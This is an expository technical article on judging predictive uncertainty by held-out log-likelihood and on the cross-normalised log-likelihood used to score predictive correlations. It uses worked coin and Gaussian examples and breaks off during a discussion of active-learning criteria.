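# Ranking predictive uncertainty by held-out log-likelihood when the true distribution is unknown

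## Held-out log-likelihood and the truth it stands in for

A predictive distribution assigns a probability to each possible outcome, such as rain or no rain tomorrow, each label an image could carry, or each strength with which a drug candidate might act on a protein. Forecasters and machine-learning researchers often prefer it to a single best guess because a sensible decision depends on how uncertain the forecast is as well as on what it predicts. The direct way to measure how good that uncertainty is would be to compare the model's distribution with the true one, from which the outcomes are drawn. Researchers can do this with synthetic data, because they specified the true distribution themselves, but not with real data. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia et al., 2019) describes the true distribution behind a classification dataset as unknown and observed only through its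 samples.

A single outcome provides little evidence about which forecast is closer to the truth. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.7, and one forecaster puts the chance of heads at 0.6 while another puts it at 0.9. If the coin comes up heads, the 0.9 forecast gave more probability to what happened, even though it is further from the truth. The worse forecast will look better in this way on about seven tosses out of ten, and no toss reveals the true probability directly. A fair comparison needs many outcomes and a rule for scoring each one under which the true probability does best on average.

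The usual rule is to take the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the outcome. Researchers fit the model on one part of the data, keep the rest back, and average this logarithm over the outcomes they kept back:

held-out log-likelihood = (1/N) × [log q(y₁) + log q(y₂) + … + log q(yₙ)]

Here q is the model's predictive distribution, and y₁ to yₙ are the N outcomes not used in training. For continuous outcomes, q is a probability density. Many papers call held-out log-likelihood "test log-likelihood". With the sign reversed, it becomes log-loss, negative log-likelihood (NLL) or cross-entropy, and lower is better. Natural logarithms give results in nats. Held-out log-likelihood is a proxy metric, a score that researchers can compute without knowing the truth and use in its place. A source of the truth, where one exists, is called an oracle.

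### Why the logarithm

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters cannot improve their expected score by reporting a distribution other than the one they believe. The rule is strictly proper if reporting any other distribution makes their expected score worse.

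Plausible scoring rules can fail this test. The simplest alternative scores a forecast by the probability it gave to the outcome, without the logarithm. On the 0.7 coin, the forecast of 0.6 scores 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54 on average, and the forecast of 0.9 scores 0.66. The true probability scores only 0.58, while a forecast of certain heads scores 0.70, the highest average possible. The rule rewards exaggeration and ranks the two forecasters in the wrong order, which more tosses won't correct.

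The log score is strictly proper, and so is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome coded as 0 or 1. Every strictly proper rule gives the true distribution the best expected score. But Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, point out that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data.

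Suppose, for example, that an event has a true probability of 1%, and compare a forecast of 0.01% with one of 5%. The 0.01% forecast gets the better Brier score on average because it is closer to 1%. The 5% forecast gets the better log score on average because the log score heavily penalises the 0.01% forecast on the one occasion in a hundred when the event happens. Ovadia and colleagues count it as a drawback that log-likelihood can over-emphasise tail probabilities, but whether it is one depends on the use. An insurer who prices a one-in-a-hundred loss as if it were one in ten thousand will probably go bankrupt, while one who prices it at 5% only loses customers. A model that assigns probability zero to something that then happens scores minus infinity, and no number of good forecasts can make up for it.

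*Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), an article on forecasting tournaments, notes that for outcomes with more than two possibilities, the log score is the only proper score that depends solely on the probability given to what happened. It is also the only one that respects conditional probability, so a forecast of several events gets the same total score whether the events are scored together or one after another.

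### The identity behind the ranking

Write p for the true distribution. Over many outcomes, the average log score of a forecast q tends to its expected value, Σ p(y) log q(y), where the sum runs over the possible outcomes. Adding and subtracting Σ p(y) log p(y) splits this into two parts:

Σ p(y) log q(y) = Σ p(y) log p(y) − Σ p(y) log [p(y)/q(y)]

The first part on the right is minus the entropy of the truth, H(p). Entropy measures how unpredictable the outcome remains for someone who knows p exactly. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, from the truth to the forecast. It is the expected log-likelihood that a forecaster loses by predicting with q when outcomes follow p. So:

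expected log-likelihood of q = − KL(p‖q) − H(p)

The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p, which is why the log score is strictly proper. The entropy term contains no q at all. Nobody knows its value on real data, but it is the same for every model, and it drops out when one subtracts one model's score from another's:

score of q₁ − score of q₂ = KL(p‖q₂) − KL(p‖q₁)

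The model with the higher expected score is therefore the one closer to the truth in KL divergence. Where the forecast depends on an input, such as an image, the identity holds at each input and the average over inputs inherits it. For the coin, whose truth has an entropy of 0.611 nats, the numbers are these:

| Forecast for heads | Score on heads | Score on tails | Expected score | KL divergence from the truth |
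|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.511 | −0.916 | −0.632 | 0.022 |
| 0.7 (the truth) | −0.357 | −1.204 | −0.611 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.105 | −2.303 | −0.765 | 0.154 |

The forecasts of 0.6 and 0.9 differ by 0.132 nats in both expected score and KL divergence (computed before rounding). A researcher who sees only the scores can recover that gap without knowing that the coin's probability is 0.7.

The gap is also the rate at which a gambler's bank would grow. Suppose a bookmaker takes no margin and sets the odds by the forecast of 0.9, while a gambler believes 0.6, which is also wrong. At every toss the gambler bets the whole bank, 60% on heads and 40% on tails. Each toss multiplies the bank by the ratio of the gambler's probability to the bookmaker's for the outcome that occurs. The logarithm of the bank therefore grows by 0.132 per toss on average, which is compound growth of about 14% a toss.

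*Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* (Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) sets out the conditions for this to work. The test outcomes must be independent draws from the distribution of interest, and the expected score must be finite. The average score over the test set then converges to the expected score as the set grows, whether the model is good or bad. A finite test set leaves sampling error, so over ten tosses of this coin, the forecast of 0.9 still comes out ahead about 38% of the time.

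The scores do not show how far a forecast is from the truth. From −0.632 and −0.765 alone, one cannot tell whether the better forecast could gain another 0.022 nats or nothing, because the same scores would fit a forecast that was exactly right about a slightly less predictable coin. For the same reason, a score means little when compared across datasets. A perfect forecast of a fair coin scores −0.693, which is lower than the flawed forecast of 0.6 scores on the 0.7 coin. Gneiting and Raftery therefore treat scores as directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations, since otherwise the scores reflect the difficulty of the data as well as the forecaster's skill.

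For continuous outcomes, the held-out log-likelihood depends partly on the units of measurement. Switching from metres to centimetres divides every density by 100, which lowers every model's score by log 100, or about 4.6 nats, but leaves the differences between models unchanged.

### Marginal and joint predictions

Each forecast so far has been a marginal prediction, which is a predictive distribution for a single outcome at a single input. A joint prediction covers several outcomes together, including how they depend on each other. Two models can make identical marginal predictions but different joint predictions.

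*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two coins. One is fair, and the other has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability, but the forecaster does not know which. The right prediction for a single toss is heads with probability 1/2 for either coin. The probability of two heads in a row is 1/4 for the fair coin but 1/2 for the trick coin, because the trick coin lands the same way every time.

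Marginal log-likelihood cannot separate these two predictions, because each scores log 1/2, or −0.693, on every single toss. Scoring pairs of tosses does separate them. If the coin is the trick coin, its two tosses match, and the trick-coin prediction scores −0.693 for the pair, against −1.386 for the fair-coin prediction. The difference arises entirely on the second toss. After seeing the first, someone who knows the coin is a trick coin predicts the second with certainty, while someone who thinks it is fair still gives heads and tails equal chances. If the coin is fair, half of all pairs are mixed, and the trick-coin prediction scores minus infinity on those pairs because it gave them no chance.

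The distinction matters for decisions. A player has ten tosses, can choose either coin for each one, and wants as many heads as possible. Tossing only the fair coin yields five heads on average. If the player starts with the trick coin, keeps it after a head and switches to the fair coin after a tail, the average rises to 7.25. Marginal predictions give no reason to start with the trick coin, because they assign both coins a 50% chance of heads.

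The same thing happens with a single choice. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) describes a service that recommends two films to a viewer of unknown taste, aiming for the viewer to enjoy at least one. Two films each have a 62% chance of pleasing the viewer. Two others have a 50% chance each, but there are two types of viewer, and each of these films almost surely pleases a different type. Choosing by marginal probability picks the 62% pair, even though both of those films disappoint the viewer more than one time in ten and both films in the 50% pair hardly ever do.

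The two coins also show the difference between aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the outcome, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the true distribution. All the uncertainty about the fair coin is aleatoric. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) remarks that nobody becomes more than 50% sure of the next toss by watching a fair coin for longer. The trick coin's uncertainty is entirely epistemic, and one toss removes it.

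A marginal prediction merges aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) illustrates this with a coin about which the forecaster knows nothing, so that every probability of heads between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. The prediction for the next toss is again 1/2, the same as for a coin known to be fair, because averaging over the possible probabilities hides the epistemic part. The joint prediction for two tosses still reflects it, since two heads have probability 1/3 for this unknown coin, compared with 1/4 for the fair coin and 1/2 for the trick coin. The tosses of any given coin are independent, and they are dependent only in the predictions of a forecaster who does not know which coin it is.

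In regression, where a model learns a function from inputs to numbers, the corresponding quantity is the predictive correlation, which is the correlation the trained model assigns between the function's values at two inputs. If it is high, learning the function's value at one input would considerably reduce the model's uncertainty about its value at the other.

### Posteriors and misspecified models

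Bayesian methods produce joint predictions by keeping many candidate explanations in play, and three terms recur wherever researchers score them.

A posterior is the distribution over a model's parameters after conditioning on data. For the trick coin, the parameter is whether it has two heads or two tails, and seeing one head moves the distribution from an even split to certainty that the coin has two heads.

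Averaging the model's predictions over the posterior gives the posterior predictive, a distribution over new outcomes. Neural networks have too many parameters for this average to be computed exactly, so practical methods approximate the posterior, the average or both.

A model is misspecified when its family of distributions does not contain the process that produced the data. This happens, for example, when someone allows only for fair coins and trick coins, but the actual coin lands heads 70% of the time. *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) explains that more data does not fix this problem, because the posterior generally concentrates on the single parameter value closest to the truth in KL divergence, so uncertainty about the parameter keeps shrinking even though the model is wrong.

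The KL identity also holds for misspecified models. However, it concerns only the predictive distribution, and a better predictive distribution does not necessarily come from a more accurate posterior.

### Oracles and reference models

When researchers generate the data themselves, they can supply the missing entropy term and report a distance to the truth. Osband and colleagues compare each model with a forecaster who knows the process that generates the labels. Wen and colleagues compare each model with the exact posterior predictive, the best forecast anyone could make from the same training data. The gap means something different in each case. Before the first toss of the trick coin, for example, an ideal learner gives heads a probability of 1/2. This learner scores 0.693 nats below a forecaster who knows which face the coin carries, but matches the exact posterior predictive. Either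 comparison subtracts the same constant from every model's score, so the ranking stays the same.

Kmicikiewicz, Rochussen and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Bioactivity Prediction with Meta-Learning Under Assay Heterogeneity*, use an oracle of the second kind. Their task is to predict how strongly chemical compounds act in a laboratory test, or assay, from as few as four measurements. For a controlled experiment they took screening data on kinases, a family of enzymes. To each kinase they fitted a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose posterior predictive has an exact formula, and they drew synthetic assays from the fitted processes. Because they know which process generated each assay, they can condition it on the same few measurements that a model receives and compute the oracle's NLL. They then report the ratio

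F = exp(NLL of the oracle − NLL of the model)

Since exp(−NLL) is the geometric mean of the densities a model gave to the outcomes, F is the ratio of the model's geometric mean density to the oracle's, and an F of 1 means the model scores as well as the oracle. On the 0.7 coin, with the truth as oracle, the forecast of 0.6 would get an F of 0.979 and the forecast of 0.9 would get 0.858.

The test used synthetic assays from a kinase subfamily absent from training. With four measurements per assay, the paper's own method, MetaHeta, scored 0.829, compared with 0.611 for the transformer neural process, an established neural method, and 0.121 for deep kernel transfer. With 32 measurements, the scores were 0.934, 0.931 and 0.874. The extra measurements brought all three methods close to the ceiling and nearly closed the gap between the first two. Plain NLL would have shown the gap narrowing, but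 not how close the methods were to the ceiling.

The true generating process is unknown for real assays, so the same researchers report plain NLL and a measure of squared error without comparing either to an oracle. With 32 measurements, MetaHeta had an NLL of 1.277 and the transformer neural process had 1.303. MetaHeta ranks first, but we don't know whether 1.277 is close to the best attainable score.

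Researchers can also use synthetic cases to test the proxies. They rank the same models by the proxy and by the oracle, then compare the two rankings, often with a rank correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

When no oracle exists, researchers can partly replace it with a reference model, whose predictions serve as a fixed point of comparison for scoring other models. They use reference models in three ways.

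Gneiting and Raftery describe the skill scores used in weather forecasting, which divide a forecast's gain over a reference by the gain an ideal forecast would make. The reference is typically climatology, the historical record for that place and date, and the ideal forecast typically predicts the actual outcome with certainty. A score of zero means that the forecast matches the reference. For a coin that lands heads with probability 0.7, with a 50:50 forecast as the reference, a forecast of 0.6 has a log skill of 0.088 and a forecast of 0.9 has −0.103. The true probability scores only 0.119, so most of a forecast's distance from 1 reflects the coin's randomness. Gneiting and Raftery also warn that skill scores are generally improper, although the rescaling does not change the order of the models on one fixed test set.

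A reference can instead provide a scale. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues, 2020) uses deep ensembles, which average the predictions of several independently trained networks. It scores a method by how many networks such an ensemble needs to match the method's log-likelihood. "As good as an ensemble of three networks" is easier to understand than a difference in nats, and it can be compared across datasets whose raw scores are not comparable.

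The third use is to supply marginal predictions to other models. In *Beyond Marginal Uncertainty*, Wang, Sun and Grosse (2020) wanted to judge predictive correlations in regression, but found that the joint log-likelihood of a batch of points depended almost entirely on the marginals. They therefore give every model the means and variances of one reference model, keep each model's own correlations, and score the result. They call this score the cross-normalised log-likelihood (XLL) and its ranking form XLLR. Ideally the marginals would come from the oracle, but on real data they have to come from another fitted model, whose marginals are only approximately right.

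## Cross-normalised log-likelihood: how it is computed

Predictive correlations matter because a measurement at one input can partly replace a measurement at another. Suppose a model's distribution is Gaussian and gives the function's values at two inputs a correlation of 0.8. Learning one value exactly then reduces the variance of the other by 0.8², or 64%. With a correlation of 0.2, the reduction is 4%.

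The difference matters when some measurements cost more or take longer than others. Wang and colleagues mention laboratory experiments on proteins, which cost money, and training runs to test a network's settings, which take time. If the results of cheap experiments correlate strongly with those of expensive ones, a researcher can run the cheap ones and skip some of the rest. Marginal log-likelihood is unaffected by errors in a model's correlations, but overstating them leads the researcher to rely on cheap experiments that reveal little, and understating them leads to unnecessary expensive ones.

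### Why plain joint log-likelihood falls short

The natural alternative is the joint log-likelihood, the log density a model gives to several held-out outcomes together. Wang and colleagues computed it for a Gaussian process, a deep ensemble and five kinds of Bayesian neural network (a network with a distribution over its weights instead of a single setting). Their evidence that the marginals almost entirely determine this score is a set of scatter plots of joint against marginal scores, with seven models in each plot and random batches of five test points. They also noted that the points in a random batch usually lie far apart, so their values are almost uncorrelated. This helps to explain the finding.

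*How to Compare Copula Forecasts?* (Fissler and Hoga, 2024) splits the joint log score into the sum of the marginal log scores and the log score of the copula, which describes how the outcomes depend on each other, separately from their marginal distributions. For two Gaussian outcomes with correlation ρ, a correct model gains an average of −½ log(1 − ρ²) nats from the copula part. That is 0.51 nats if ρ is 0.8, but only 0.005 if ρ is 0.1. Making the standard deviations 20% too large lowers the average score by 0.030 nats per outcome, or 0.059 for the pair, which is more than ten times the gain from modelling a correlation of 0.1 perfectly.

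*Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar argument with a bag of M coins. Each coin has its own unknown probability of heads, with all values between 0 and 1 equally plausible, and each toss uses a coin picked at random. The best forecaster treats two tosses of the same coin as dependent. A careless one treats every toss as an independent toss of a fair coin, which gives the right marginals but the wrong joint prediction. Over a batch of τ tosses, the careless forecaster's log-loss exceeds the best forecaster's by at most order τ³/M. With 1,000 coins and batches of ten, only about 4% of batches contain the same coin twice, and the difference is about 0.0025 nats per batch, out of a total log-loss of 6.93.

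How general this finding is depends on the data. Kirsch, Kossen and Gal (2022), in *Marginal and Joint Cross-Entropies & Predictives for Online Bayesian Inference*, restate it in terms of total correlation, which is the joint log-likelihood minus the sum of the marginal log-likelihoods. They agree that total correlation is probably negligible for random batches from curated datasets, since these tend to be as diverse as possible. They expect it to grow as data become more redundant, as when a dataset contains several copies of each image.

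Choosing strongly correlated points would not solve the problem by itself. Suppose pairs of outcomes have a true correlation of 0.8. A model with that correlation but standard deviations 20% too large has an expected joint score of −2.39 nats. A model with the right standard deviations but a correlation of 0.7 scores −2.36, so it ranks first although its correlation is worse. XLL therefore changes both the marginals and the batches, whereas Osband and colleagues change only the batches. They use dyadic sampling, which draws repeatedly from two inputs. *A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling* (2025) later adopted this scheme.

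### From a correlation matrix to a score

Computing XLL starts with the candidate model's covariance matrix for the test points. For a Gaussian process, a formula gives this matrix. For most Bayesian neural networks, Wang and colleagues estimate it from 1,000 or 5,000 functions, depending on the model, drawn from the approximate posterior. For each pair of inputs, they multiply each function's deviations from the mean at the two points and average the products. For the deep ensemble, they treat each of its 100 networks as one draw. With only 100 draws, a correlation that would be zero in an unlimited ensemble will typically be estimated at around 0.1 or −0.1.

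Dividing each covariance by the two standard deviations gives the candidate's correlation matrix, C. The reference model then supplies a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each point. Multiplying C by these standard deviations produces a new covariance matrix, with the candidate's correlations and the reference's variances. The XLL of a batch of b outcomes y is the log density of y under a Gaussian with that covariance and the reference's means:

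XLL = log N(y | μ, S C S)

Here S is the matrix with the reference's standard deviations on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Writing out the Gaussian density shows what the candidate contributes:

XLL = −(b/2) log 2π − Σ log σᵢ − ½ log det C − ½ zᵀC⁻¹z

The vector z contains the standardised residuals, zᵢ = (yᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ, which measure how far each outcome lies from the reference mean in reference standard deviations. The first two terms are the same for all candidates. The third is zero for a candidate with no correlations and increases as correlations get stronger, because strong correlations concentrate the density on fewer combinations of outcomes. The last term subtracts more when the residuals do not follow the pattern that C implies, so strong correlations raise the log-likelihood only if the outcomes show them.

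For each test point, the algorithm builds a batch from the points most strongly correlated with it under the reference model. It ranks correlations by absolute value, so strong negative ones count too. Wang and colleagues used batches of five and averaged the XLL over all batches. The same outcome can appear in many batches, so the batch scores are not independent, and their number overstates the amount of evidence.

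The reference model thus affects the score through the batches as well as the marginals. If a candidate wrongly assigns a strong correlation to two points that are uncorrelated under the reference, those points will seldom share a batch, so the error will lower the candidate's score only slightly.

Computing XLL requires no further training. According to the notes with their code, Wang and colleagues compute it from test-set predictions saved after an ordinary regression run. They also published their own models' predictions, so other researchers can score a new model against them.

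### Two points without noise

Take two outcomes with mean 0, variance 1 and a true correlation of 0.8. "True" here refers to the oracle's posterior predictive. As with the coins, the dependence exists only for a forecaster who does not know the function. If the reference model has the correct means and variances, a candidate with correlation c has an expected XLL of

−log 2π − ½ log(1 − c²) − (1 − 0.8c)/(1 − c²)

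A candidate with correlation 0.8 scores −1.838 + 0.511 − 1 = −2.33 nats, and a candidate with correlation 0 scores −1.838 − 1 = −2.84. The gap of 0.51 nats is the KL divergence between the two distributions, and also the mutual information between the two outcomes. A candidate with correlation 0.95 scores −3.14, which is worse than assuming no correlation. When the marginals are correct, XLL therefore penalises exaggerated correlations as well as missing ones.

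### Observation noise

Real outcomes usually contain noise on top of the function's value. Wang and colleagues explain in their appendix that the predictive covariance in practice is the function's covariance plus the noise variance on the diagonal. The noise increases each outcome's variance but not the covariance between outcomes, so it weakens their correlation. If the noise variance equals the function's variance, a correlation of 0.8 between function values becomes 0.4 between outcomes. The gap between the right candidate and an uncorrelated one then shrinks from 0.51 nats to 0.09.

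The reference replaces a candidate's total variance, but the candidate's own split between noise and uncertainty about the function still affects its correlation matrix. Suppose the true correlation between outcomes is 0.4, as above. One candidate has the correct function correlation of 0.8 but sets the noise variance to three times the function's variance, so its outcomes have a correlation of 0.2. Another has a function correlation of 0.6 and the correct split, so its outcomes have a correlation of 0.3. The second candidate scores 0.018 nats higher, although its function correlation is further from the true value.

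Wang and colleagues gave every model the true noise variance in their experiments on synthetic data, so errors in estimating the noise could not affect XLL there. On real data, models have to estimate the noise, and a low XLL may reflect a poor noise estimate as well as poor predictive correlations.

### When the reference model is wrong

Return to the two points without noise, and suppose that the reference's standard deviations are twice as large as they should be, or half as large. The expected scores, in nats, become:

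| Candidate's correlation | Correct reference | Standard deviations doubled | Standard deviations halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.84 | −3.47 | −4.45 |
| 0.6 | −2.43 | −3.20 | −3.48 |
| 0.8 (the truth) | −2.33 | −2.96 | −3.94 |
| 0.95 | −3.14 | −2.68 | −9.13 |

Each reference puts a different candidate first. With doubled standard deviations, the candidate at 0.95 beats the truth by about 0.29 nats. This happens because the difference between two outcomes with a correlation of 0.8 has a variance of 0.4, and dividing the outcomes by standard deviations that are twice too large reduces that variance to 0.1, exactly what a correlation of 0.95 implies. Halving the standard deviations makes the outcomes look too far apart, and the candidate at 0.6 wins by 0.46 nats.

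A doubled standard deviation can even make the score favour correlations that don't exist. If the two outcomes are truly uncorrelated, a candidate with a correlation of 0.7 or −0.7 scores 0.10 nats higher than one with a correlation of 0. Both correlated candidates concentrate their density more, which raises the score when the reference has spread it too widely.

Wrong means can similarly favour a wrong correlation. Suppose the true correlation is 0, the variances are right, and the reference's means are too low by one standard deviation at both points. The outcomes then tend to lie above both means, as if they were positively correlated. A candidate with correlation 0.5 scores −3.69, about 0.14 nats higher than the true correlation's −3.84. If the means were off in opposite directions, a candidate with correlation −0.5 would win by the same margin.

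These are large errors. A standard deviation that is only 10% too large moves the best-scoring correlation from 0.80 to 0.83, which would affect only close contests. Wang and colleagues prove a general bound on the effect. Let ξ be the KL divergence from the true marginals to the reference's, over a batch of b points. Let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of the candidate's correlation matrix, which for two points is 1 − |c|. They compare the KL divergence from the true joint distribution to the one that XLL scores with the part that comes from the correlations alone. When ξ is small, the two differ by an amount of order

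b^(3/2) √ξ / λ

If the reference's marginals are exactly right, ξ is zero and a higher expected XLL means better correlations. The bound is less useful when the marginals are only nearly right. For batches of five and a ξ of 0.01 nats, b^(3/2) √ξ is 1.1, while in the example above a candidate with correlation 0.7 scores only 0.04 nats below the true correlation of 0.8. The actual error may be much smaller than the bound, but the theorem does not guarantee the order of closely matched models. Noise helps because it keeps λ from approaching zero. The proof also shows that errors in the standard deviations contribute in proportion to √ξ and errors in the means in proportion to ξ, so when the errors are small, those in the standard deviations are the greater concern.

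Other scoring rules for copulas share XLL's requirement of correct marginals. Fissler and Hoga prove that, in general, no scoring rule for copulas alone gives the true copula the best expected score. Such rules do exist when all forecasts share the same, correct marginals, which is the situation XLL is meant to create. When the shared marginals are wrong, the true copula is no longer guaranteed the best expected score.

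Fissler and Hoga also simulated forecasts of five financial series over 150 days, with one forecaster's correlations closer to the truth than the other's. Their test attributed a difference to the copulas in 58.8% of runs when both forecasters had slightly wrong marginals, but in only 24.4% when both had badly wrong marginals. The marginal errors in this simulation varied randomly from day to day around the correct values, and mainly made the better correlations harder to detect.

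A systematic error can reverse the order, as Yang and Li (2026) show with real data in *Archimedean Copula Inference via Taylor-Mode AD*. They modelled the time to the first abnormal result for each of 53 laboratory tests across 85,229 admissions to intensive care. They compared three copula families, Clayton, Frank and Gumbel, which differ in how extreme values cluster. They repeated the comparison with Kaplan–Meier marginals, which follow the data without assuming a particular shape, and with fitted Weibull and lognormal marginals. The table shows the copula's negative log-likelihood per admission, where lower is better.

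| Marginals | Clayton | Frank | Gumbel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan–Meier | 4.947 | 5.067 | 5.222 |
| Weibull | 5.197 | 5.263 | 4.850 |
| Lognormal | 5.048 | 5.250 | 5.228 |

Clayton scores best and Gumbel worst with Kaplan–Meier marginals, but Gumbel clearly scores best with Weibull marginals. Yang and Li attribute the reversal to the Weibull curves, which fit the data poorly and leave a pattern that resembles dependence among extreme values. The scores come from the data used for fitting, although the Kaplan–Meier order also held on a separate test set. A combination with Weibull marginals has the best score in the table despite their poor fit, so the copula score cannot show which marginals to trust.

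Estimating dependence raises the same difficulty as scoring it. *Maximum pseudo-likelihood estimation in copula models for small weakly dependent samples* (2022) cites simulations by Fermanian and Scaillet (2005) in which wrong marginals led to severe overestimates of dependence. *Bayesian Modular Inference for Copula Models with Potentially Misspecified Marginals* (2026) proposes limiting each marginal's influence on the estimated dependence according to how badly that marginal fits.

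### Averaging over several reference models

On real data, nobody knows which model has the best marginals, and picking one as the reference might favour a particular candidate. Wang and colleagues therefore use each candidate as the reference in turn. They compute every candidate's XLL under each reference and report its average across references. For XLLR, they rank the candidates under each reference and average the ranks. With seven candidates, the ranks run from 0 for the best to 6 for the worst.

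Ranks do not depend on the level of the scores, which varies with both the reference and the dataset. The paper's average XLLs are near 6.9 nats on the Naval dataset and near −3.4 nats on the Concrete dataset, so an average across datasets would mean little.

The two-point table shows how ranks can also help within a dataset. If XLL is averaged over the table's three references, the candidate at 0.6 scores best, with −3.04 against −3.08 for the truth, because the reference with halved standard deviations produces the largest differences and dominates the average. If the candidates are ranked under each reference instead, the truth comes first once and second twice, which gives it an XLLR of 0.67, while the candidate at 0.6 gets 1.00. One reference is too wide and another too narrow, and these errors largely cancel when the ranks are averaged. However, ranking ignores the size of a lead, so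 a thousandth of a nat counts as much as half a nat.

The references' errors don't cancel if they are all wrong in the same way. If every reference's standard deviations were doubled, the candidate at 0.95 would rank first every time and receive a perfect XLLR of 0. The agreement between references would make this wrong result look more reliable.

The references probably share some errors. They all treat outcomes as Gaussian, so heavy tails or skew affect all of them. Following the original paper on each method, Wang and colleagues also assumed the same noise variance at all inputs for every model except the deep ensemble. If the noise actually varies across inputs, the predictions of six of the seven references will tend to be too wide where there is little noise and too narrow where there is a lot. Judging by the two-point example, these references will favour correlations that are too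 strong in low-noise regions and too weak in noisy ones. The ensemble may avoid this error, but it contributes only a seventh of each average rank.

The models are also trained on the same data, and may all fail to capture the same feature of the function. Neighbouring test outcomes would then lie on the same side of every reference's mean. This error is hard to separate from what XLL is meant to measure, because a positive predictive correlation means that errors at two points tend to have the same sign. If both outcomes are higher than predicted, the oracle's correlations may account for it, or the references may have failed to capture something that was clear from the training data, and the residuals would look the same in either case. A reference trained on more data than the candidates would share fewer of the candidates' errors.

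Wang and colleagues checked how much the choice of reference matters and found that the order of the models was fairly consistent across references. Their slides show that one of those references was the oracle. This is stronger evidence than agreement among the candidates alone, because if all the candidates had shared an error large enough to reorder the models, the ranking under the oracle would have differed. But this kind of oracle requires synthetic data, and the models had been given the true noise variance, which removes one of the most likely sources of shared error on real data.

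Researchers can look for errors of scale without an oracle. Fissler and Hoga recommend checking the calibration of the marginals alongside any comparison of copulas. For a Gaussian reference, the standardised residuals should have a standard deviation of about 1. If the reference's standard deviations were twice as large as they should be, the residuals would have a standard deviation of 0.5, which a few dozen held-out outcomes would reveal. An overall standard deviation of 1 can still result from errors that offset each other, such as a reference that is too wide in quiet regions and too narrow in noisy ones, so researchers have to repeat the check in different parts of the input space.

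## Cross-normalised log-likelihood: how it was validated

On real data the reference marginals are never exactly right, so Wang and colleagues tested whether XLL still ranks models sensibly. They began with synthetic data, where they could compare each model's predictive correlations with the true ones. They then used the models to choose training data for a second model, a task in which better correlations should lead to better choices. Finally, they checked XLL and XLLR against both results, or against the task alone on real data, where the true correlations are unknown.

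### Correlations that are known exactly

The synthetic data come from a Gaussian process. The notes in *Code for "Beyond Marginal Uncertainty"*, the paper's software repository, describe its kernel, the function that gives the covariance between the values at two inputs. It is the limit of a Bayesian network with one hidden layer of ReLU units as the layer becomes infinitely wide. A ReLU unit outputs a weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise. The network's output adds up many such units with independent random weights, so by the central limit theorem its values at any set of inputs become jointly Gaussian. In the simplest version, without bias terms, the correlation between the values at two inputs depends only on the angle θ between them:

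correlation = [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ] / π

This gives 1 for two inputs in the same direction, 0.61 at 60 degrees, 0.32 at right angles and 0 for opposite directions.

These are the correlations before any training data. After measurements at inputs X with noise variance s², the covariance between the values at x and x′ becomes

k(x, x′) − k(x, X) [k(X, X) + s²I]⁻¹ k(X, x′)

where k is the kernel and I the identity matrix. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the true predictive correlation. The measured outcomes do not appear in the formula, so with this oracle the true correlations depend only on where the measurements were taken.

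The metacorrelation is the Pearson correlation, across pairs of inputs, between a model's predictive correlations and the true ones. Wang and colleagues also mention a Spearman version, which compares only the order. A metacorrelation of 1 means the model's correlations are a perfect linear function of the true ones, but not necessarily equal to them. The table below compares two models on three pairs of inputs. The last row shows how far each model's expected XLL per pair falls below that of the true correlations when the reference marginals are correct and there is no noise.

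| | Truth | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Second pair | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Third pair | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Metacorrelation | 1 | 1 | 0.93 |
| XLL lost per pair (nats) | 0 | 0.086 | 0.009 |

Model A halves every correlation and still gets a perfect metacorrelation. Model B is much closer to the truth on the strongest pair and loses about a ninth as much XLL as Model A. Metacorrelation, the oracle measure, can therefore disagree with XLL even when XLL works perfectly. Good agreement between them in an experiment suggests that the models differed mainly in whether they got the pattern of correlations right, and less in whether they got the overall strength right.

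### Choosing data for a known test set

In active learning, a model chooses which inputs to label next from a pool of unlabelled ones. The usual aim is to predict well on new data. *Causal-EPIG* (2025), which applies active learning to the estimation of treatment effects, contrasts this inductive aim with the transductive aim of predicting well on a specific, known set of inputs. Wang and colleagues used the transductive version. The selecting model is given the test inputs without their outcomes, and it selects the pool points expected to be most informative about those outcomes.

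They compared three criteria for choosing points. Total information gain (TIG) measures how much an outcome would reveal about the function as a whole. For a Gaussian process it equals ½ log(1 + v/s²), where v is the variance of the function's value at the candidate point and s² is the noise variance. TIG uses only the marginal uncertainty, so it doesn't depend on the test set.

Marginal information gain (MIG) measures how much a candidate's noisy outcome would reveal, on average, about the function's value at a test point. *Transductive Active Learning* (Hübotter, Treven and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to the physicist David MacKay, who proposed it in 1992. For Gaussian predictions, the information about one test point is −½ log(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the candidate's noisy outcome and the function's value at that point.

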